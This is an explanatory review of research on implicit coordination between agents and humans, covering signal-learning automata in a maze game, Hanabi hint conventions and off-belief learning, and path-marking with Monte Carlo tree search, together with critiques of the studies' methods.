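To recognise signals, the helper has a deterministic finite automaton for each of its four directions. This is a simple machine with a fixed number of states. It starts in one state, every move takes it to a state that depends only on the current state and the move, and it accepts the sequence if it finishes in an accepting state. An automaton for the "up" signal that accepts any number of down-up pairs needs only four states:

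| Current state | After "down" | After "up" | After "left" or "right" | Accepts if the sequence ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Half a pair | Failed | Failed | No |
| Half a pair | Failed | Whole pair | Failed | No |
| Whole pair | Half a pair | Failed | Failed | Yes |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | No |

The helper learns these tables with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. In L*, a learner asks two types of question of a teacher who knows the correct automaton. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the automaton accepts a particular sequence. In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether its current guess is right, and if it isn't, the teacher provides a sequence for which the guess is wrong.

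L* keeps two sequences in separate states only if some continuation would make one acceptable and not the other. In the example, adding "up" to "down" completes a pair, but adding "up" to an empty sequence does not, so "down" and the empty sequence need different states. One pair and two pairs can share a state because any continuation makes both acceptable or neither. By grouping sequences this way, the algorithm can infer a rule from a few examples.

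In the maze, the seeker is the teacher. The helper extracts the signal from the seeker's moves and tries an action, and the seeker answers yes or no. After a yes, the helper knows that the signal belongs to the automaton for that action and not to the other three, whereas a no rules out only one action. The seeker can't inspect the helper's automata, so the helper can't make a real equivalence query. Instead, it asks a fixed number of yes-or-no questions and then assumes its automata are right.

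The helper learned from 100 recorded paths, ten from each of ten 9×9 mazes, and learning an automaton took less than half a second. It then combined the four automata into a transducer, a machine that outputs an action instead of accepting or rejecting. Chen and colleagues' method avoids building every combination of states, which would take a lot of computation (four automata with four states each already have 256 combinations). Because the automata use moves rather than positions, the helper can use them in any maze, as long as the seeker uses the same code.

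The learned automata did not match the seeker's code exactly. Chen and colleagues listed the sequences accepted by the learned automaton and by the true one, up to the same length, and divided the number on both lists by the number on at least one, so a perfect match would score 1. The automaton for "right" scored 0.80, "left" 0.67, and "up" and "down" 0.58 each. A mismatch only does harm if the seeker uses a sequence that is on one list but not the other, which may be why the helper performed better than these scores suggest.

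### How well the signals worked

Chen and colleagues tested the helper in simulation on 50 configurations for each of two maze sizes, with 100 trials per configuration. They compared it with a helper that did not try to coordinate and with one that received direct messages.

| The helper that reads moves | 9×9 mazes | 12×12 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, against no coordination | 61.54% higher | 72.84% higher |
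| Success rate, against direct messages | 3.92% lower | 7.48% lower |
| Walls the seeker remembered, against no coordination | 49.4% fewer | 69.8% fewer |
| Error rate of the remembered walls, against no coordination | 56.2% lower | 60.8% lower |

Success rates did not differ statistically significantly between reading moves and receiving direct messages, though that doesn't prove the two are equally good. Reading moves also took more steps. In the example above, six of the seeker's eight moves were signals, and a direct message would have made those six unnecessary.

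A shorter code would use fewer moves, but walls limit how short it can be. In an open space, the seeker could signal any of four actions in two moves by stepping out and back in one of four directions. But it asks for help where walls are in its way. In a dead end, only one neighbouring square is open, so the seeker would have to signal the action by the number of times it steps out and back, which would take two, four, six or eight moves.

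If the helper does anything other than what the seeker asked for, the seeker assumes that a wall on the helper's side got in the way. It remembers that wall and never plans a route through that spot again. If the helper had actually misread the signal, the seeker now believes in a wall that doesn't exist. A few such mistakes can force it into long detours or leave it with no route to the treasure. They happen because the helper has no way to refuse a request. It can only do something else, so the seeker can't tell whether the helper was blocked or misunderstood the signal.

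### Whether this is coordination "without communication"

The paper's title is accurate if communication means a separate channel for messages. In the ordinary sense, though, the seeker communicates constantly, by making extra moves whose only purpose is to inform the helper. These moves use up turns, but so do hints in Hanabi, which are clearly messages. The experiment therefore tests communication through actions alone, using a code.

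The seeker had that code from the beginning and never changed it, which removes much of the difficulty of forming a convention. The human pairs in the Tacit Communication Game had to settle on meanings for themselves. So did the 95 people in *Integrating stereotypes and factual evidence in interpersonal communication*, who moved an avatar to show a partner where an object was hidden on a 3×3 board. According to that paper, pairs in such games settle on a small set of strategies that differs from pair to pair. An agent that had learned one person's code might therefore have to learn a new one for the next person.

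The helper also learned from yes-or-no answers, which are messages outside the game. With only four actions, a seeker can convey any of them without a code by saying no up to three times. The answers belong to the learning stage, so they don't directly explain the test results, but two players who couldn't communicate outside the game would not have them. The helper would have to guess from the seeker's next moves whether it had done the right thing.

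The comparison with direct messages is also limited, because the direct message named only the action the seeker wanted. Detours and messages carried the same content, so the experiment isolates the effect of form, and it shows that detours were only slightly less successful. It doesn't show that moves are nearly as good as conversation. In a conversation, the seeker could describe its walls and the helper could explain that it was blocked, which would prevent the false walls.

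Finally, no human took part. The simulated seeker plans carefully and signals consistently, whereas the human senders in Buidze and colleagues' experiments mixed side trips, zigzags and plain walking. Chen and colleagues argue that their method can handle a seeker that takes suboptimal routes, because it learns from what the seeker does, but they leave human partners to future work. A person would probably wander into dead ends, change signals mid-game and sometimes answer a yes-or-no question wrongly. Wrong answers could do the most damage, because standard L* treats every answer as true.

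## Rule-bound hints in the card game Hanabi

Unlike the seeker in the maze, which had to signal through its own moves, Hanabi players have signals set by the rules. These signals are few and players can't use them often, so they still add meanings of their own.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team builds one stack per colour from 1 up to 5 and scores a point per card, so 25 is a perfect score. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so only the partner can see them. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. If a played card doesn't fit on its stack, the team loses one of its three lives. A team that loses all three scores zero under the standard rules.

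To give a hint, a player names one colour or rank and points to every matching card in a partner's hand. "Your second and fifth cards are red" is legal, and the partner also learns from it that the other three aren't red. Pointing to only one of the two red cards is illegal, and so is saying "play your second card". Giving a hint takes a turn, so it is an action as well as a message. The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one for each hint, and gets one back when a player discards a card or completes a stack.

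Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. Naming both the colour and the rank of the 25 cards the team needs to play, one card at a time, would take 50 hints. One hint can cover several cards, but 29 hints are still too few to identify them all.

### One hint, two readings

Suppose Anna and Bob have just started a game. The red 1 is on the table and the other stacks are empty. Anna sees that Bob holds a red 3, a green 4, a blue 2, a yellow 3 and a white 4, but she knows nothing about her own cards. Bob tells her, "Your fourth card is red."

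| What Anna takes into account | Kinds of card it could be | Copies she can't see | Copies that would fit on a stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cards she can see | 25 | 44 | 14 |
| The literal content of the hint | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| The convention "play the card I just touched" | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Before the hint, the fourth card had a 32 per cent chance of being playable (14 in 44). Taken literally, the hint lowers this to 25 per cent, because only a red 2 would fit and two of the eight unseen red cards are 2s. A literal reader therefore has more reason to leave the card alone. If the players share the convention, the card must be a red 2 and Anna can safely play it. Without a convention, Bob would have to use another turn and another token on the hint "2" to make her equally sure.

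A drawback of the convention is that Bob can no longer say "red" just to inform Anna. If her fourth card were the red 5, he might want to stop her from discarding it, since the deck has only one. He would then need a hint that she wouldn't take as a request to play, such as "5".

People often arrive at such interpretations of hints without agreeing on them first. According to Bard and colleagues, even beginners in their first game point out playable cards, and they confidently play cards they can only partly identify by considering why their partner mentioned that card at that moment.

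Experienced players take this further in a move called the finesse. Suppose the first of three players tells the third, "You have a 2." The card is the red 2, which isn't playable yet because nobody has played the red 1. The white 2 is playable, so the third player may well assume the card is white and play it by mistake. The second player sees this risk and infers that the hint makes sense only if they themselves hold the red 1, probably as their newest card. They play that card, the third player can then play the red 2, and the team has played two cards using one token.

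### Private codes

Programs also develop conventions, but often ones that no person would guess. Researchers commonly train them by self-play, in which a program plays very many games with copies of itself and adjusts its policy towards whatever scores well. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a convention in which a hint of "blue" means that the partner should play their leftmost card, whatever its colour. This works between copies because they developed the convention together, but a person would take the hint to be about the blue cards.

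A program can score equally well using "blue" or "red" for this purpose. Chance events early in training determine which it uses, and a second training run may produce a different choice. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point. The team gains 10 points if Bob guesses right and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. He can also decline to guess, which earns the team half a point.

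The researchers trained ten pairs by self-play. Every pair learned to use the free light, but for some "on" meant dog and for others it meant cat. When the researchers matched each Alice with each Bob, about half the new pairs scored 10 and the rest lost 10.

The same thing happens in Hanabi on a larger scale. Agents trained with a self-play method called SAD averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) describes another set of policies whose scores fell from 23.97 to 6.26. The rules, the hints and the players' interests were the same in both kinds of game, which differed only in whether the partners gave the hints the same meanings.

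### Off-belief learning

Hu and colleagues' off-belief learning prevents private codes by making the program interpret every past move as if a random player had made it. A random player's choice of hint carries no hidden meaning, so a code can't develop. The program still learns the hint's literal content, such as that a card is green, because a correct hint is true even if a random player gives it.

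The program still assumes that its partner will play well from now on. Hu and colleagues express the combination as

a weighted average, which in simpler notation is

$$V_{\text{learn}}(h_i) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_i, \pi_0)\, V_1(h)$$

Here $h_i$ is everything player $i$ has seen and done so far, and $h$ is a full history of the game, including the hidden cards. $P(h \mid h_i, \pi_0)$ is the probability of $h$ given $h_i$ if the random policy $\pi_0$ had chosen all the moves. $V_1(h)$ is the reward the team can expect from this point if everybody follows the new policy, $\pi_1$. The program learns to maximise the left-hand side.

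In the pet game, if Bob assumes the light came on at random, he won't guess, because a blind guess earns nothing on average. Turning on the light therefore earns half a point, while ending the game earns 1 and removing the barrier earns 5 (10 minus 5). Alice learns to remove the barrier, and agents from different training runs all score 5 when they play together. If Alice also expected Bob's future actions to be random, she would end the game instead.

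In Hanabi, the program trains a second network to guess its own hand from the literal facts. Each time it evaluates a move, it draws a possible hand from these guesses and simulates the partner's reply and its own next turn. Hu and colleagues say that just adding a literal estimate of the hand to the program's input would not work, because the agents would still develop conventions around it.

They then repeat the process. A first-level agent interprets past moves as random, a second-level agent interprets them as a first-level agent's moves, and so on. In the example above, a first-level Anna would see a 25 per cent chance of success and keep her card. A second-level Anna would assume that Bob tends to share useful facts, so she would think the red 2 more likely. Conventions return, but each has a traceable reason. Hu and colleagues prove that, with fixed settings, a given starting policy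 leads to exactly one new policy, so separate training runs should in theory produce the same result.

They tested the agents with their own copies, with agents from other runs of the same method, and with Clone Bot, a program trained to imitate people's moves on a gaming site. These are the average scores for two players:

| Training method | With own copies | With other training runs | With Clone Bot |
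|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (self-play) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The Other-Play method stops agents from building codes on interchangeable features such as the colours. The SAD agents used different network designs, so their row isn't strictly comparable. At the first level, two players who both rely on literal information alone can earn about 21 of the 25 points. The literal reader scores much lower with Clone Bot, whose hints follow human habits, and each further level raises the score.

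Hu and colleagues note that, unlike human partners, their agents can't adapt to each other or introduce new conventions during a game. Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022) claims that many Hanabi players found these agents more intuitive to play with than earlier ones, but it gives no figures.

### What people make of their partners

Two older experiments showed that people care about more than the score. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) describes a 2019 study in which Liang and colleagues compared an agent that chose hints for what they would imply with one that chose them by a measure of information. In 246 completed surveys, 41 per cent of the first agent's partners thought it was human, against 24 per cent of the second's. In 2021, Siu and colleagues found that people preferred a rule-based partner to a learned one, although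 the two agents had similar scores. At that time, the best rule-based agents averaged 15 points with people, while human pairs on hanab.live averaged 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021).

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) supports the 2021 finding with a larger experiment, in which 241 people played with a range of agents, including off-belief agents of levels 1, 2 and 4. The final score only weakly predicted whether people liked their partner. Three other measures predicted this better: how varied the agent's moves were, how often it made plainly good or bad moves, and how well it played with other programs. Discarding a card that the player knows is playable, for example, is a plainly bad move.

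In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) had 94 students each play two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers and two with a learned agent called Rainbow. Players could communicate only through hints. After each pair of games, the students rated how cooperative their partner was on a scale from 1 to 6. Human partners averaged 4.1, Piers 3.7 and Rainbow 2.4.

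The gap between the two agents was 1.22 standard deviations, more than five times the gap of 0.23 between Piers and a human. The students learned whether their partner was human just before giving their ratings, which could explain the small difference between people and Piers, but not the large one between two machines. Rainbow had learned by playing with Piers, so its trouble was that it had adapted to a single non-human partner, and the result isn't direct evidence against self-play.

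### Testing agents on imitation humans

Experiments with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built artificial substitutes for human players. They trained networks to predict the human player's next move, using 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. The two-player versions scored zero in 11 and 18 per cent of games with their own copies because they couldn't handle unfamiliar positions. The researchers then trained the networks further by self-play, with a penalty for departing from human moves, and the share of zero scores fell to 0.1 per cent or less.

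The finished two-player proxies chose the same move as the human 63 per cent of the time, and the human's move was among their top two choices 82 per cent of the time. Challenge entrants each get 1,000 games with the proxies, which stay on the organisers' server so that nobody can train against them.

In the first two-player results, the fourth-level off-belief agent had the highest average score, 21.04, without training on human games. The best method that used the small set of human games released to entrants scored 19.41, and an ordinary self-play agent scored 10.16. The proxies scored 22.76 when paired with copies of themselves.

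The language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43, or 9.91 when the researchers gave it a description of the conventions that hanab.live players use. With or without the description, at least half its games scored zero. With three players, it averaged 14.38 without the description and 14.62 with it, ahead of the other baselines that had only the released data, though that comparison didn't include the off-belief agent. The model dates from early 2025 and played only 100 games, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

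The proxies were trained only on games that follow the "H-group" conventions, a collection of strategies that hanab.live players combine in different ways. An agent that does well with the proxies may do less well with casual players who don't use these conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues leave testing the proxies in games with people to future work.

### How much a hint conveys beyond its content

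In both the human games and the proxies' games, players knew on average less than one of the two facts (colour and rank) about each card they played, counting only what hints had told them. Fukushima and colleagues devised a way to measure what happens in such cases. For every card played, they calculate the probability that it would fail, given only the hints' literal content and the visible cards. For Anna's fourth card, this is 75 per cent. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate:

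$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of cards played, $\hat{p}_i$ is the calculated probability that card $i$ fails, and $y_i$ is 1 if it failed and 0 otherwise. Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what they have seen in the game, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content.

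They applied the measure to 425 games from hanab.live and to 2,035 games from a 2017 study in which people played with one of three agents, called Outer, Intentional and Full. Outer gives hints that add information the human lacks. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular action from the human. Full does the same and also interprets the human's hints as requests.

| Who played the cards | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
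|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with human partners | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| Humans with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Humans with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Humans with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| Simple rule-based agents with one another | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

If human pairs had always played the card with the lowest calculated risk on the same turns, 15.6 per cent of their plays would have failed. That is three times as many as actually did, so playing safe doesn't explain their success.

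The comparison between the three agents is the most informative, because all three used the same channel and the researchers chose the agent at random for each game. Outer's hints gave slightly more literal information, ruling out 39 per cent of the remaining possibilities in the human's hand, against about 36 per cent for each of the other two. Yet cards that people played straight after a hint from Outer failed 31 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent after a hint from Full or Intentional. People seem to have treated a hint as a request to play, but Outer's hints often weren't. The difference also held within individuals, since 58 of the 64 people who played with both Intentional and Outer had a larger gap with Intentional.

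People with an AI partner also did badly when they played a card that no hint had pointed to. These plays failed 84 per cent of the time, against a predicted 72 per cent. In human pairs, they failed 22 per cent of the time, against a predicted 69 per cent. One possible explanation is that people took the absence of a hint from the agent as a signal, as they would with a person, when it wasn't one.

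The gap does not prove that two players share a convention. An agent that simply plays whatever card its partner touches can reach a gap of 15.5 points if the partner happens to hint playable cards. Fukushima and colleagues also cannot rule out that the hanab.live players chatted or drew conclusions from each other's pauses. Two of the 228 people in the older study made more than half of its human plays, although the overall gap with AI partners changes little when each person is weighted equally (14.6 points instead of 16.4). The near-zero gap between rule-based agents does not generalize to all AI agents, since most of the rule-based ones played only cards they were sure of. Off-belief agents playing with their own copies had a gap of 1.6 points at the first level and 21.7 at the fifth, a level that Hu and colleagues trained but did not report on.

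### A fair test or an artificial obstacle

The argument for restricting hints is that players then have little to go on except each other's reasons. If Bob could say "play your red 2", Anna wouldn't have to think about Bob, and the game would be close to solitaire. Siu and colleagues add that the restriction removes many other influences on how people feel about a machine. An agent can't win anyone over by being polite or fluent. The closed list of hints also lets Fukushima and colleagues calculate each hint's literal content exactly, which nobody can do for ordinary sentences.

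Similar situations arise outside games. Bard and colleagues mention a driver who can't see a pedestrian but works out from the stopped cars ahead that someone must be crossing. Divers can communicate only with hand signs.

A program can score highly in Hanabi without reasoning about what its partners are thinking. HatBot, a program for five players, assigns a number to the best action for each of the other four, adds the numbers, and chooses a hint that encodes the remainder when the total is divided by a fixed number. Each partner can see the other three partners' hands, so they can work out those players' numbers and subtract them to find their own. One hint therefore tells four players what to do. WTFWThat, a program with a similar code, averaged 24.89 points in five-player games and got a perfect score in 91.5 per cent of them, but it needs partners who know the code.

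The rules also forbid players from asking what an unclear message means, which is what most teams would do first. Attig and colleagues base their rating scale on a theory of joint activity in which a good partner makes its state and intentions obvious, signals problems and responds to guidance. A Hanabi player can do these things only indirectly. An agent could be poor at guessing what "red" implies and still be a good colleague if it could ask, "Do you want me to play it?" People playing in person don't fully accept the restriction. Bard and colleagues note that they pick up on eye movements and on how long a partner takes to decide.

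Choosing an agent's partners carefully answers the objection about codes. An agent can succeed with copies of itself through a private code, so that score is no evidence that it understands anyone else. When it plays with people it has never met, it has to work out what they mean, and the results with Outer and Intentional show that the restricted hints can then reveal a real difference between agents. Even then, the score partly reflects familiarity with the habits of a particular group of players. The human pairs in Fukushima and colleagues' study and the games behind Dizdarević and colleagues' proxies both come from hanab.live, where players can learn from a published system of conventions.

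The objection about asking is harder to answer because none of these experiments had the same people play with the same agent both with hints alone and with questions allowed. They therefore don't show whether the agents that people understand best through hints would also be the best partners in conversation.

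## Marking the path one wants the partner to take

A Hanabi hint describes a card, and the partner has to work out what to do about it. A mark on a maze board shows the partner what to do, and the partner has to work out why. Chen, Zhao and colleagues use marks in the version of Gnomes at Night where both players see the treasure and may take several steps before handing over the token. A player marks a series of squares for the partner to visit. The researchers call this series a multi-step intent and write it as

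$$\zeta^H = \{x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_m\}$$

where $H$ is the human who marked the squares, $x_1$ is the first square and $x_m$ the last.

When turns are this long, a request for a single step covers only part of the time the partner holds the token. One-step requests may already have been a problem in the version with typed messages. In a maze where a long wall cut off the treasure, human pairs did much better than people paired with an agent, and Chen and colleagues suspected one-step requests as a cause.

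Marks are fixed signals, since a player can only choose among the 81 squares, but players can combine them. In open space, a player can request four different one-step paths and 108 different four-step paths (4 × 3 × 3 × 3), even without counting those that turn straight back. Unlike a detour, marking a path uses no steps.

### Requests, forecasts and facts

Other researchers use "intent" differently. In *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, Chiossi, Li and Wintersberger (2025) use it for an agent's own intentions, which people need to understand to work with it safely. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), each agent imagines the path it is about to take and sends its teammate a compressed version. Like the trail of arrows in Overcooked, these messages are forecasts, and they are wrong if the sender does something else. A marked path shows the moves the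 sender wants the receiver to make, so it isn't wrong if the receiver doesn't follow it.

This agent treats a marked path as one consideration among several, not as a command, and may take another route. The marks often give a clue to a fact they don't state. For example, a player who asks the partner to move up through a particular spot probably can't move up there themselves. The agent doesn't use this clue because of the way its memory works.

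### Trusting deeds over words

For each square and direction, the agent keeps a probability that the human could make that move. Each probability starts at 0.5, and the agent updates it based on what the human does with the token, ignoring what the human has marked.

Some deeds are better evidence than others. Suppose the human has the token and the agent doesn't know whether the human's way up is open. If the human moves up, it is open, and the probability rises from 0.5 to 1. If the human goes somewhere else, there may be a wall, or the human may just have preferred another direction. To see how much this second kind of evidence is worth, imagine that a human who could go up here would do so 60 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule then gives

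$$P(\text{open} \mid \text{went elsewhere}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.29$$

If the same thing happens again, the probability falls to about 0.14.

Learning this way is reliable but slow. In a sample game from Chen, Zhao and colleagues, the agent had identified the boundaries of one room by step 100 and worked out the overall layout by step 620. The median game in their user study lasted a little over 100 steps. An agent that started such a game with an empty memory would end it still unsure about most of the human's walls.

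Words can mislead an agent that trusts them. In the typed-message version, when a human rejected a request, the agent recorded the requested move as blocked. Chen and colleagues found that some of the recorded walls didn't exist, perhaps because the person had made a mistake or the language software had misread a sentence. The agent can't make this error about a move that the token has actually made.

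Words can still help players cooperate. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, people played three simple games with no information about their opponents, with cheap talk, or with knowledge of what the opponent had done in the previous round. Messages and past actions both led to more cooperation and higher payoffs than no information. In *Words, Deeds and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich gave some players both. Results were better when messages and past actions pointed to the same action, and worse when they conflicted. The messages in these experiments announced the sender's next move, and senders could lie. In the maze nobody gains by lying, so an agent has less reason to disregard what a partner tells it.

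An agent can also learn from both sources at once. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a program called CLIPS that helps a person whose goal it doesn't know. In one of their examples, the person says "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are several red keys. CLIPS considers each goal the person might have and a joint plan for reaching it, and asks how well the plan explains both what the person did and what they said. In slightly simplified form,

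$$P(g, \pi \mid a, u) \propto P(g, \pi) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, \pi)\, P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

where $g$ is the goal, $\pi$ the joint plan, $s_t$ the state of the game at step $t$, $a_t$ the person's action and $u_t$ their words. A language model estimates the last term. CLIPS leaves its own actions out of the evidence, because an assistant that had been standing still might otherwise conclude that the person didn't need any help. It was significantly more accurate and more helpful than programs that followed instructions literally or relied on a single source of evidence.

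CLIPS infers a goal, while the maze agent knows the goal and has to infer walls, but the same reasoning would work. Suppose people who can't move up from a square ask the agent to make that move 80 per cent of the time, and people who can move up ask 20 per cent of the time. After such a request, the probability that the human can move up should fall from 0.5 to 0.2, whereas the actions-only memory leaves it at 0.5. If people often marked squares carelessly, the two percentages would be closer together and the agent would give each mark less weight.

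### How marks influence the agent's choice

The agent picks its actions with IntentMCTS, a version of Monte Carlo tree search. This method tries out many possible continuations of the game and spends most of its effort on those that have gone well so far. Before every action, the agent runs 100 trial continuations. In each one it follows a branch of moves it has already explored, adds a new move, and then plays at random for up to 100 steps. It records the result at every position along the branch. When it has to choose between explored moves, it takes the one with the highest value of

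$$\frac{Q(v')}{N(v')} + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(v)}{N(v')}}$$

$N(v)$ is the number of trials that have passed through the current position $v$, $N(v')$ is the number that went on to $v'$, and $Q(v')$ is the total reward of those trials. The first term favours moves that have earned high rewards, and the second favours moves the agent has rarely tried. After the last trial, the agent takes the action it has tried most often. Handing over the token counts as an action and has the same penalty as a step.

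For its own turns in these trials, the agent considers only moves that its walls allow. For the human's turns, it considers all four directions and looks up the probability $\delta$ that the move would work. The estimated reward of such a move is

$$q = r + \gamma\left[\delta q' + (1-\delta) w\right]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $q'$ is the reward from the new square, and $w$ is the average reward from the square where the token stays if there is a wall. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.99, so later rewards count slightly less. If $q'$ is 60, $w$ is 40 and the agent knows nothing about the wall, the estimate for a step that loses one point is $-1 + 0.99 \times 50$, or 48.5.

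The marks come in as extra reward. Reaching the treasure earns 100 points and every step costs 1. When the agent's own move lands on the $i$th of $m$ marked squares, the planner adds a bonus of $\lambda^{m-i}$, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, a path of four squares gives these values:

| Marked square | Bonus | Bonus minus the cost of the step |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.729 | −0.271 |
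| Second | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| Third | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0 |

The agent loses about 0.56 points by following the whole path, instead of 4. The bonus never exceeds the penalty for a step, so the agent can't gain points by walking up and down the marked squares. But pacing between the last two squares loses it only 0.1 points for every two steps, while handing over the token loses it 1. The agent has a reason to move on only if it finds a way to the treasure during its trials.

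Because the bonus is largest at the end, the agent may skip some of the squares in between. Chen, Zhao and colleagues compare an agent that follows all $m$ squares with one that finds a shortcut of $n$ steps and lands only on the last:

$$J_{\text{follow}} = \sum_{t=0}^{m-1} \gamma^t\left(\lambda^{m-t-1} - 1\right), \qquad J_{\text{skip}} = \gamma^{n-1} - \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t$$

For the four-square path, following scores −0.56 and a two-step shortcut scores −1, so the agent prefers to follow. For a ten-square path, following scores −3.39, which is worse than a four-step shortcut (−2.97) but better than a six-step shortcut (−4.90). The agent therefore follows short paths closely and treats long ones more as requests to reach the last square.

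This comparison leaves out what happens after the last marked square. If that square is the treasure, the agent collects 100 points there, and because of the discount, arriving two steps sooner makes that reward worth about 2 points more. The two-step shortcut then beats the four-square path by 98.0 to 96.5. A human who marked the longer path would see the agent leave it immediately, with no indication of why.

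### Simulated partners

Chen, Zhao and colleagues first had pairs of agents play each other in three 9×9 mazes. Each maze has 81 possible starting squares and 80 possible goals for each start, or 6,480 configurations. They ran ten trials of every configuration in all three mazes, for a total of 194,400 trials per method. A trial counted as a success if the pair reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

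Before handing over the token, the agents produced their marks by planning the route to the goal with the lowest point total. Each ordinary step added 1 point, and asking the partner to get through a wall added a penalty of $10(1-\delta)$. This penalty was 5 points, as much as five ordinary steps, at a spot where the agent knew nothing about the partner's walls ($\delta = 0.5$), and zero at a spot it had seen the partner cross ($\delta = 1$).

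Three methods used tree search: IntentMCTS, a version that ignored marks, and a version that used a one-step mark only to choose between equally good moves. The fourth, a simple heuristic agent, followed the shortest path towards the goal, handed over the token when it met a wall, and took a random action 20 per cent of the time to avoid getting stuck.

The heuristic agents reached the goal in 88 per cent of trials, and all the tree-search agents did so in more than 99 per cent. The heuristic agents did well in easy configurations but had trouble when both players faced a wall at the same square and had to detour. Marks were not necessary for reaching the goal, since the tree-search version without them also exceeded 99 per cent, but marks made the pairs faster. IntentMCTS took fewer steps and handed over the token less often than the other two search methods.

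A further test compared four ways of awarding the bonus. The averages below are geometric means, which reduce the influence of very long trials:

| Where the bonus goes | Bonuses on a four-square path | Steps | Handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More towards the end ($\lambda$ = 0.9 here) | 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 44.21 | 17.11 |
| The same on every square | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 45.69 | 17.45 |
| Mostly on the last square | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 1 | 45.98 | 18.09 |
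| Only on the first square | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 46.31 | 18.03 |

The rising bonus did best, but the differences are small. The range within one geometric standard deviation of its average is 11 to 173 steps, so the choice of bonus matters far less than the particular maze and chance in the search. The rising bonus also gives the most points in total, 3.44 on this path compared with 2 for the equal bonus, so its advantage may come from the larger total rather than the rise.

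The second and fourth rows are the best evidence on whether longer requests help. Both give half a point per rewarded square, but one rewards the whole path and the other only its first square. Rewarding the whole path led to 1.3 per cent fewer steps and 3.2 per cent fewer handovers than rewarding only the first square. This suggests that most of the benefit of marks, at least between simulated agents, comes from the first square.

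### Eighteen students

In the user study, 18 university students each played three configurations with each of three agents: the heuristic one, the single-step one and IntentMCTS. Each agent therefore played 54 games.

| Agent | Games won | Success rate | Median steps | Median handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 21 of 54 | 38.89% | 104.5 | 38.5 |
| Single-step intent | 28 of 54 | 51.85% | 114.5 | 31.5 |
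| Multi-step intent (IntentMCTS) | 31 of 54 | 57.41% | 103 | 26.5 |

IntentMCTS finished 18.52 percentage points (ten games) ahead of the heuristic and 5.56 points (three games) ahead of the single-step agent. Chen, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the results support their hypothesis that IntentMCTS coordinates more efficiently, but they give no significance test. If the games were independent and two agents were equally good, a gap of ten games or more would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, and a gap of three or more over 60 per cent of the time. These figures are rough because the games weren't independent: each student played nine of them in the same maze. A proper test would compare each student's results with the different agents. Still, a three-game lead is too small to show that longer requests helped.

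Practice may also have affected the results, because the students had the same maze and the same three configurations in every session. The researchers varied the order of the agents but didn't balance it perfectly. The heuristic agent was last in the order in 26 per cent of cases, IntentMCTS in 32 per cent and the single-step agent in 42 per cent. If students improved as they learned the maze, this would have put the heuristic agent at a disadvantage and helped the single-step agent.

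The pattern is clearer for handovers than for steps. IntentMCTS needed 12 fewer handovers than the heuristic and 5 fewer than the single-step agent, but was only 1.5 steps ahead of the heuristic. The step counts are also harder to interpret because 43 to 61 per cent of games failed, depending on the agent, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean that a pair reached the treasure quickly. Students rated IntentMCTS best on all five survey scales that the researchers analysed: mental demand, frustration, effort, performance and satisfaction. Many liked being able to understand what was going on, even when they didn't notice better results.

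None of the comparisons isolates the effect of the marks. The heuristic agent plans in a completely different way from IntentMCTS. The single-step agent uses the same kind of search, but it receives a shorter request and gives it less influence, using it only to break ties between moves that look equally good. A single-step agent with a bonus for the marked square would have separated the effects of these two differences.

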